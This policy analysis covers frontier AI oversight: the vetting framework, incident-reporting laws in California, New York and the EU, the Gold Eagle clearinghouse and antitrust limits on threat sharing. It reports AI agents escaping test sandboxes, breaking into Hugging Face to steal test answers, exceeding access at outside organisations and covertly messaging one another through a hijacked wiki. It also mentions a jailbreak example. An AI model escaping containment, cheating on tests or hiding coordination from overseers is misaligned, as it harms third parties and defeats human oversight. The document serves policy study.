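The critics' argument best fits a start-up with its first frontier model. The start-up can ask the government whether the model is covered, but it may not know what security the government requires, how much of its engineers' time the review will take or what happens if it declines. Semafor reported industry worries that companies left out of the briefing would stay away because they knew too little. If the start-up takes part, it may wait 30 days for the government and another four weeks while trusted partners use the model. A company with six months of cash would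 spend nearly a third of it during that wait, whereas OpenAI can sell its older models in the meantime.

Few start-ups are in this position, however, because the framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art models. A start-up that was still catching up could gain customers while the leaders waited for review. The disadvantage would begin once its own models were advanced enough to be covered, which is also when it would become a serious competitor.

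*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review exempts open models. Their developers can therefore launch whenever they like. Axios added that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. The exemption would be an odd choice if the government wanted to protect the big closed developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

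Nolan reports that some companies that make open models still worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. For example, a hospital's purchasing manager may well ask for a reviewed product to help with appointment letters, even if the review tested only hacking ability. No sales figures support this prediction so far. The exemption for open models may not last, since the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) cites sources who said that open models could be included in the future.

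The clearest losers are companies that want to use a covered model and are not chosen as trusted partners. If two firms sell security software to banks and only one is a partner, that firm can use the new model from the first day of the partner phase and start finding flaws that its competitor's tools miss. The competitor doesn't know what it lacks, why officials left it out or whether it can apply. With GPT-5.6 the head start was 13 days, which most businesses can tolerate but which could matter when firms compete for a large contract. A partner phase that lasted months would be worse.

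The way officials seem to choose partners adds to the problem. If they take names from developers' customer lists, a company that isn't already a customer has little chance of being chosen. That favours large, established buyers more than it favours large developers. Protect Democracy also notes that independent and open-source programmers seemingly have no way to become partners. This is a strange gap in a programme meant to get flaws repaired, because banks and hospitals run a lot of software maintained by small groups of volunteers.

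Hidden criteria also make favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines officials approving the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened. If it did, outsiders could not tell, because there are no published criteria to compare the decision with.

### Proposed remedies

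The easiest remedy is to publish the seven pages and keep the benchmarks and thresholds secret. A new entrant could then see what the review involves before deciding whether to take part. A few passages about security might need to stay private. Foreign governments would learn something about the procedure, but not which attacks the tests contain or how well any model did.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. The security firm in the example above could then at least find out whether it qualified. However, companies would shape their applications to fit the criteria, and officials would have to check more applications. More partners would also mean more places from which someone could steal the model. A published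 standard seems worthwhile despite these problems, since officials could limit the number of partners and keep their names confidential.

The Federation also objects that the director of the NSA helps set the standard for covered models and then decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, so the Federation considers the extra time and expense manageable. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be a good check on technical mistakes but a weaker one on political pressure. Adding an assessor would also take up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days.

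Others want Congress to take over. Representative Lori Trahan is a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier models under civilian leadership. Civilian officials could explain their decisions more openly, but CAISI, the obvious candidate, would need far more money and would still depend on the security agencies for secret information. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Developers would then know what the government could do to them and how to appeal, but the government would have an explicit legal power to hold back their models, which is closer to licensing than anything in the June order.

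## Reports that the law requires

When access is voluntary, a developer decides what an agency learns about its models. A reporting law takes that choice away by specifying which companies must report, what triggers a report, when it is due, who may read it and the penalty for not reporting. The United States has no federal law of this kind for frontier models, so the duties come from a few states, mainly California and New York, and from the European Union.

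### The federal rule of 2023

The United States briefly had a federal reporting requirement. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, the most powerful models. The requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and gather information from it, for national defence.

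A company had to report a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, an operation being a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly four months to perform that many. The order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological data such as gene sequences. The reports had to cover the planned training, who held the model's weights, how the company protected them, and how the model did in safety tests.

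A reporting duty triggered by training applies early in a model's development, even if the company never means to release the model. But the amount of computation used in training is only a rough measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities with less. Critics also doubted that the Defense Production Act could support regular reports on commercial software. No court settled that question, because President Trump revoked the executive order that imposed the duty on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its regulations.

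### What California, New York and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came next. It took effect in January 2026 and kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor had commissioned. Large developers must write and publish their own safety rules, then follow them. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious incidents and the risks of using their own models internally.

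New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of this. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315.

The EU's AI Act covers more companies. Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe must keep technical documentation ready for the EU AI Office. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), they must also prepare information for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the company must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

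| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Who must report incidents | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same definition | A "serious incident" |
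| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Other reports to officials | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | Notice of a model that crosses the threshold; documentation on request |
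| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
| Public access | No records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Confidentiality rules apply |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

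Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code sets deadlines for the reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta, which has not signed, has the same duty to report but can more easily dispute what counts as undue delay.

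A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue that fails to report an incident risks a fine of $1 million in California and up to $600 million in Europe. Both state laws reserve their main penalties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A start-up that has trained a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but neither law sets a fine if it doesn't.

The states will also have trouble detecting missing reports. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they go to the attorney general or a federal authority, but this helps only if an employee knows about the problem and is willing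 to come forward.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that New York's law adds friction because it covers much the same risks as California's under a separate regime, but the extra work of reporting incidents should be small. Although a developer will have to file twice, with different deadlines, the two states define an incident identically and require the same four facts: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A company that meets New York's deadline will have nearly finished its California report.

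### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself. The company had switched off the filters that normally block such work and put the agents in an isolated environment. The agents escaped onto the internet and, to get the answers to the test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible. Most of them ran on an unreleased research model, and others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

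In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined a security incident at OpenAI under the laws of California, New York and Illinois and concluded that the company arguably did not have to report it.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, when either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means an event involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial loss was limited, so none of these applies. Under the same wording, if a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt or the damage became catastrophic.

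The remaining kind of incident is deception, in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. This looks like cheating, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that the facts public in July didn't show whether the agents tried to hide it. The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because the test was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

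They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk expressly mentions cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, which supports a case against OpenAI. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and a raid on one company for test answers falls some way short of that. A cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI to report anyway, but a court could well decide that it didn't have to.

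If the incident qualified, the reporting deadlines depend on when OpenAI discovered it, which was 21 July at the latest. California's 15-day deadline would have been no later than 5 August. New York's law was not yet in force, but its 72-hour deadline would have been no later than 24 July.

New York's reporting period can also start earlier, because it runs from when a developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's later technical report on the break-in showed that the company had missed several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. Under California's wording, a company that overlooks such signs has arguably not discovered an incident. In New York, it would be harder for the company to plead ignorance once its staff had the relevant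 facts, even if nobody had concluded that an incident had occurred.

In Europe, OpenAI would report to the AI Office. It has signed the Code of Practice, so a report on a cybersecurity breach discovered on 21 July would have been due by 26 July. But the duty to report applies only once a model is on the market, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company mainly blames the research model, which was never on the market. This defence is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved and which OpenAI had released to the public on 9 July. The Commission could argue that the involvement of one released model is enough, and OpenAI could reply that the test would have gone differently without the research model.

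An anonymous article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes an official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. If the quotation is accurate, the Commission learned of the break-in through a voluntary report, even though the legal duty to report may not have applied.

American states have used their ordinary investigative powers. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. Officials can use a subpoena to demand far more than the four facts in an incident report, but only after they have heard that something happened.

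The repealed federal rule would have applied to the research model if its training passed 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI would then have had to tell the government that the model existed, how it protected the weights and what its safety tests had found. The rule set no deadline for reporting a break-in, but officials would have known about the model before it happened.

### A report without a clear deadline

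A second case did lead OpenAI to file an incident report with the European Commission. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months, written roughly 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and filed the report later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

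The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived. The incident happened in the spring, and OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks before commenting publicly, so the report may have been very late. However, the Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, and the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage, so it is unclear whether any deadline applied.

Outside researchers found the agents on the wiki. Neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed them. A shorter deadline would not have helped, because every deadline in these laws starts when the developer learns of an incident. A company that monitors its agents badly will find fewer incidents to report than one that monitors them well, and an agency that only counts reports could conclude that the careless company is safer.

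### The Commission's questions and the research exemption

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Before that, it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. According to The Next Web, it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. The Next Web also quotes a lawyer who warns that refusing an information request is now "finable on its own". A separate regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts and hears a company's defence (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

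The first use of these powers concerns the summer's incidents. Besides the Hugging Face case, an Anthropic model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews first reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

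Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described the requests without naming the companies. They cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question is whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, and that it wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No formal investigation had begun by 6 December.

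OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents inside one.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting round this by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment. The Commission counts "loss of control" and "cyber offense" among the systemic risks of AI, according to Fortune (2026). It could argue that a company that sells one model in Europe and tests it alongside a stronger one has to assess what the pair might do. This reading seems reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol but strained for a model the company never released. Both incidents also happened before 2 August, so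 the companies may dispute whether the new fines can apply.

If the exemption holds, European reporting duties will miss much of the danger from models that developers run only internally. If it does not hold, developers may have to report every experiment that goes slightly wrong, and some might move risky tests outside Europe, though the Commission would still have authority over the models they sell there. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, the German think tank cep asks the Commission to clarify how the rules treat incidents that happen before a model reaches the market.

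The AI Office also has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe, put its staff at 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety. The office can call on a panel of 60 outside experts, which held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

### How reports could reach other agencies

California's SB 53 allows, but does not require, the Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law's list of what they may share does not include the summaries of risk from developers' internal use of their models, and the office must limit access to those summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

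For national security, the summaries would be more useful to federal agencies than the incident reports. An incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, often when the public already knows. A summary might describe an unreleased model that has started to evade its monitoring, which agencies could act on sooner. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that states collect these summaries and then restrict who can see them.

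New York's law allows broader sharing. The amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lets the office pass both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. That phrase seems broad enough to include CAISI, the NSA or another state. The office is part of a financial regulator, and Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that it share reports through an existing secure platform for financial regulation.

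Suppose a developer tells New York in its quarterly summary that a research model has twice tried to disable its monitoring. The office could put the summary on the platform, where authorised officials in a state such as Texas could read it even though their state did not require the report. The office could also send it to CAISI, which could ask the developer for access to the model. California would probably have received much the same summary but would have no clear authority to forward it. New York could therefore become the main route by which state reports reach federal agencies.

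The plan to share these reports with other states has two problems. New York exempts the reports from its own public-records law, even after sharing them, but it can't change the receiving state's law. A journalist there might be able to request a document that New York promised to keep secret. To prevent this, the states would need a confidentiality agreement, or the receiving state would need its own exemption. The office is also allowed but not required to share reports, so an official who worries about leaking a trade secret can decide not to.

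California and New York both let developers meet state incident-reporting requirements by following an equivalent or stricter federal standard, if the state approves it. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) suggests that such clauses may make courts less likely to find that a future federal law has displaced the state ones. New York requires a copy of each report sent to the federal government, but California does not, so it could fail to learn of incidents at companies based there. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, so this option remains hypothetical.

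Sharing confidential information between the EU and the United States also requires a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which allows the Commission to exchange such information with non-EU countries that have signed one. American officials could then learn from the EU about an incident at an American company. This route is indirect, but the EU can demand documents that CAISI can only request.

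The agencies that receive the reports must also be able to use them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's first year by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, found that the state still needs to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and to strengthen the organisations that can assess it. The study also lists how to sort incident reports among the choices that will shape how the law works for years. Duty officers at the Office of Emergency Services normally deal with floods and wildfires, so they will need help to decide which reports about software are urgent. One of Carnegie's contributors has since joined the office, which should help somewhat.

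### Secrecy and public accountability

The Office of Emergency Services takes incident reports through a confidential portal, and the public cannot get them through a records request. The legislature's stated reason is that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Even state legislators may receive versions with passages removed as trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025).

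The argument for keeping reports secret is convincing in the first days after an incident, when a report might describe a flaw that nobody has repaired yet or the method by which an agent escaped. Secrecy also encourages candour, even though the report is compulsory. The law requires only a short statement, and its definition of an incident is loose enough for a company's lawyers to conclude that nothing reportable happened. They will probably do so if they expect the report to appear in the newspapers.

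Complete secrecy, however, prevents anyone outside government from checking whether companies report or whether officials act on what they receive. The anonymised yearly summaries do little to fix this. There are so few frontier developers that a summary detailed enough to be useful will often identify the company, so officials are likely to publish something vague. California's first summary is due in 2027. Until then there is no public evidence on whether confidentiality has made reports franker.

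The Hugging Face case is some evidence for openness. After OpenAI's announcement, outside researchers and employees of rival companies publicly asked how hard the escape had been and whether the company had seen similar behaviour before. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants a law that makes developers publish records of what their engineers asked and what the agents did. Such records would answer many of these questions, but attackers could learn from them how the break-in worked, so developers would have to delay publication until repairs were made and leave out some details.

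Aviation has a workable compromise, which cep recommends as a model for part of the problem. Independent investigators examine accidents, including those on test flights, and publish their findings. Pilots can also report near misses in confidence. An AI version would keep early reports and minor incidents confidential, then publish an investigator's account of each serious incident once the developer had fixed the flaw. This would require investigators with access to the developer's logs, and neither state now employs such a team. New York could start without a new statute because its law lets the office consider further reporting and publication rules, including for information that emerges after an incident.

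## Sharing threat information, and the limits set by antitrust law

Developers send incident reports to the authorities, but to stop the same attack from working again, they also need to warn other possible targets, many of which are their competitors. No American law requires these warnings. One law protects companies that share them, but antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other and, even more strictly, what they may agree to do about the threat.

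### How developers warn one another

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed to exchange three categories of information, described in the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The first is weaknesses in models, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards) or tampered training data. The second is threats to models, including who is trying to break in and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

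For example, one member might find that users can get hacking instructions from its model by disguising the request as a school exercise. It tells the other five, who try the trick on their own models and adjust their filters if it works. They may use the information only for nine safety and security purposes, such as testing models and detecting threats. Their sales staff may not use it to tell customers that the first member's model is unsafe.

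The Frontier Model Forum credits the first year of sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it gives no examples, so outsiders cannot check the claim. As of May 2026, the exchange still included only the six members in the pilot, without xAI or any government agency.

CSET suggested that the Forum could act as a contact point for national security agencies. It also described a more ambitious idea from a bipartisan group of senators, an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Such centres collect threat reports from one industry, remove details that would identify the victims and pass on the rest. American banks have had one since 1999. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for an AI centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. A centre could admit developers outside the Forum and give agencies a regular way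 to send warnings back. But some companies would probably share less if officials took part.

### The government's clearinghouse

The June 2026 order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. It covers flaws in software generally, such as those in a bank's payment system or the code that runs a water plant. An attempt to steal a model's weights would not obviously belong there, so Gold Eagle doesn't replace the proposed centre.

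The Treasury manages the Gold Eagle clearinghouse with help from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs the platform that receives reports of software flaws. The clearinghouse is meant to deal with the volume of these reports. If 50 companies use the same AI model to scan free software maintained by two volunteers, those volunteers may get 50 reports of one flaw and another 200 of flaws that don't exist. Gold Eagle's staff and software are supposed to check the reports, merge duplicates, rank the rest and send them to people who can fix the flaws, but they can't order anyone to do so.

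Officials said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and checking reports of flaws. A month later, the experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) could not tell how much it would achieve. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, saw value in checking and merging reports but doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts. She warned that without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Such delays would defeat the purpose, because attackers can now use AI to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack within minutes.

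Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, thought the government should not have built it. He thought private groups were doing the job well, and Congress had already given the public part of it to CISA, which the administration then cut back. Stamos has a commercial interest in the private alternative, but other experts also questioned why the Treasury was in charge. The choice may reflect the fact that banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but the Treasury lacks the working relationships with programmers that CISA and Carnegie Mellon have built over decades.

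A central store of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for spies, since one break-in could reveal weaknesses in hundreds of products. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported in July that administrators were still building a way to distribute findings without leaks.

*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists other open questions about the programme, including which companies take part and how long they keep findings to themselves. As with trusted partners, companies inside the programme could get a head start on rivals outside it. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) objects that state-run clearinghouses invite regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that oversees it, and let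 officials see proprietary algorithms and weights. The worry about capture is reasonable while the list of participants stays private. The worry about exposing proprietary technology seems overstated for Gold Eagle, because a developer can scan software with its model and share the results without sharing the model.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In autumn 2026, researchers at the security firms Wiz and Calif and at OpenAI found two critical flaws in it during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The flaws were in PHP itself, so a website was exposed even if its owner's code had no flaws. An attacker could use the PHP flaws to read data or take control, according to DiMolfetta's *US agencies urge fixes for programming language flaws* (2026).

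The researchers followed the usual procedure of telling the maintainers privately and saying nothing in public until a patch is ready. The maintainers have to confirm the flaw, write the patch and check that it doesn't break anything. They then publish the patch and the warning together, so that website owners can fix the flaw as soon as they hear about it. Disclosure was planned for 22 October.

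Details leaked on 20 October, and PHP released its patches at about 14:00 UTC the next day, The Hacker News reported. For about a day, attackers could study the details while website owners had no official fix. Owners could leave their sites running and risk an attack, or restrict access and lose visitors. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

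By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the PHP flaws (DiMolfetta, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*, 2026). Attempts take little effort, however, and most of these probably failed. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, announced successful attacks and then withdrew the claims. Several experts had found ways to exploit the flaws by 25 October, and the next evening CISA told civilian agencies to install the patches by that Thursday (Greig, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, 2026). CISA said in its notice that attackers were exploiting the flaws, but it counts failed attempts as exploitation. SC Media UK reported that the confirmed successes at that point were against a researcher's decoy servers, and nobody had reported mass break-ins.

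The leak therefore took away a day of preparation and caused a good deal of disruption and some false alarms, but apparently didn't lead to a wave of stolen data. It could easily have been worse. When WordPress, a popular program for building websites, released a patch in July, attack code began to appear in public within hours, according to the security firm Searchlight Cyber. Researchers had compared the repaired code with the old version to find the flaw. If someone had worked that fast on the PHP leak, attackers would have had a working method for most of a day before a patch was available.

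The case also shows why more sharing isn't always safer, since any organisation that gets an early warning might leak it. Telling a company to have its engineers ready on Wednesday, without describing the flaw, gives it much of the benefit with much less risk.

### What protects a company that shares

A company's lawyers can think of many reasons to keep a threat warning private. It might reveal a trade secret to a competitor, or a journalist might get it from an agency through a freedom-of-information request. Customers might sue over the data in it, and a regulator might treat it as an admission of wrongdoing.

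The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 deals with most of these worries. It protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which is information that helps to identify an attack or a weakness, such as the address of a malicious website, and of defensive measures, such as a filter that blocks the address. Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing either one under the Act's rules, according to the text published by GovInfo.

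Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that information companies share under the Act is exempt from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. Trade secrets keep their legal protection, and the Act limits how regulators can use the information against the company that supplied it. In return, the company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat before sharing. Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, have recently found no violations of that rule.

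Under the Act, competitors also don't break antitrust law by exchanging threat indicators or helping each other against a cyberattack. The exemption is narrow, and PolicyRisk's *Title 6 Domestic Security* lists price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanging information about prices, customers or future plans among the practices that remain illegal.

Congress wrote the Act before frontier models existed, and it covers some AI threats more clearly than others. It plainly covers the network address of someone trying to steal model weights. A jailbreak may qualify as a way of defeating a security control, at least when it is meant to attack a computer system. A finding that a model gives good advice on growing a dangerous virus is hard to call a cyber threat, so the Act does little to support sharing information in the Forum's third category.

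It is unclear whether the Act protects companies from lawsuits over reports they make to the government through the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. That protection normally depends on using a channel that the Department of Homeland Security set up, but the Treasury manages Gold Eagle. Reports pass through a platform that CISA also uses, which may be enough to qualify. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises companies that are unsure to look for protection in the programme's contracts as well.

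The Act may not last beyond 11 December 2026, when its current extension ends. It originally expired in September 2025 after ten years, and Congress has since kept it going with short extensions and several gaps. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups had asked Congress to add a ten-year renewal to the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill contains one, but the Senate version does not.

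The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible. He will support a long renewal only if it includes a provision barring officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The administration wants a renewal without conditions. In July, an official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act.

The Congressional Research Service warns that some sharing might collapse if the Act lapsed permanently. But Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that he had not seen "too much change", although uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting. The companies he knows best already trust one another and may expect Congress to keep renewing the Act, so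 his experience is weak evidence of how a permanent lapse would affect developers that have never shared anything.

### Why antitrust law restricts exchanges between rivals

Competitors often have good reasons to talk, but sharing some information can make them compete less. Two developers might both plan to cut prices in March because each expects the other to launch a better model then. If one learns that its rival has postponed the launch until June, it can keep its price up for three more months. Customers then pay more, even though the companies haven't agreed on anything. Information about computing capacity or training schedules can have the same effect, which is stronger in an industry with few sellers, such as frontier AI.

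The main American law on this is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves ("per se"), including those between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. Companies can't defend such an agreement by proving that it had benefits.

Judges apply the "rule of reason" to most other arrangements, including most exchanges of information. The government or another challenger must first show that the arrangement substantially harms competition. The companies can respond by showing that it also benefits competition, for example through a better product. The challenger still wins if the companies could have achieved that benefit with less harm. For information exchanges, courts consider how many companies are in the market and what they exchanged. Sharing last week's prices for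 named customers is much riskier than sharing an industry average from two years ago. An exchange can also be evidence of a secret agreement to fix prices.

Companies have less official guidance on this than they once did. In 2023 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew a set of policies that many industries had used as a safe harbour. Under those policies, an exchange of information was usually safe if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, with none supplying more than a quarter of the data. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in early 2026 they invited comments on new guidance. The Justice Department gave a more specific indication of its views in November 2025, when it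 proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would let RealPage train its software on competing landlords' private data only if the data were at least a year old.

The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because the information is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans.

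European law is stricter in one respect. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and a single meeting can be enough to establish such a practice. If one developer tells a rival its release date and the rival listens without objecting, the European Commission can presume that the rival took the date into account when planning its own business. Companies can defend an arrangement by showing that it brings benefits, that customers get a fair share of them, that the restriction is indispensable and that real competition remains. EU cybersecurity law encourages companies to share threat information but contains no antitrust exemption like the one in the American Act.

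### Warnings about attacks and about distillation

A warning about an attack is the easy case under antitrust law. If Google tells OpenAI that a criminal group is using a certain jailbreak to write malware, both can protect their users and neither learns anything about the other's prices. The American exemption probably applies, but the warning should pass the rule of reason even without it, and it should be lawful in Europe too. The engineers can still create an antitrust risk by including commercial details, such as the name of a large customer that the group attacked and the date when its contract ends.

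Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a harder case. A company might open thousands of accounts, ask a leading model millions of questions and train its own model to give similar answers, at a fraction of the cost of developing those abilities itself. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing products. Reuters reported in November that officials and people close to the Chinese industry disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains.

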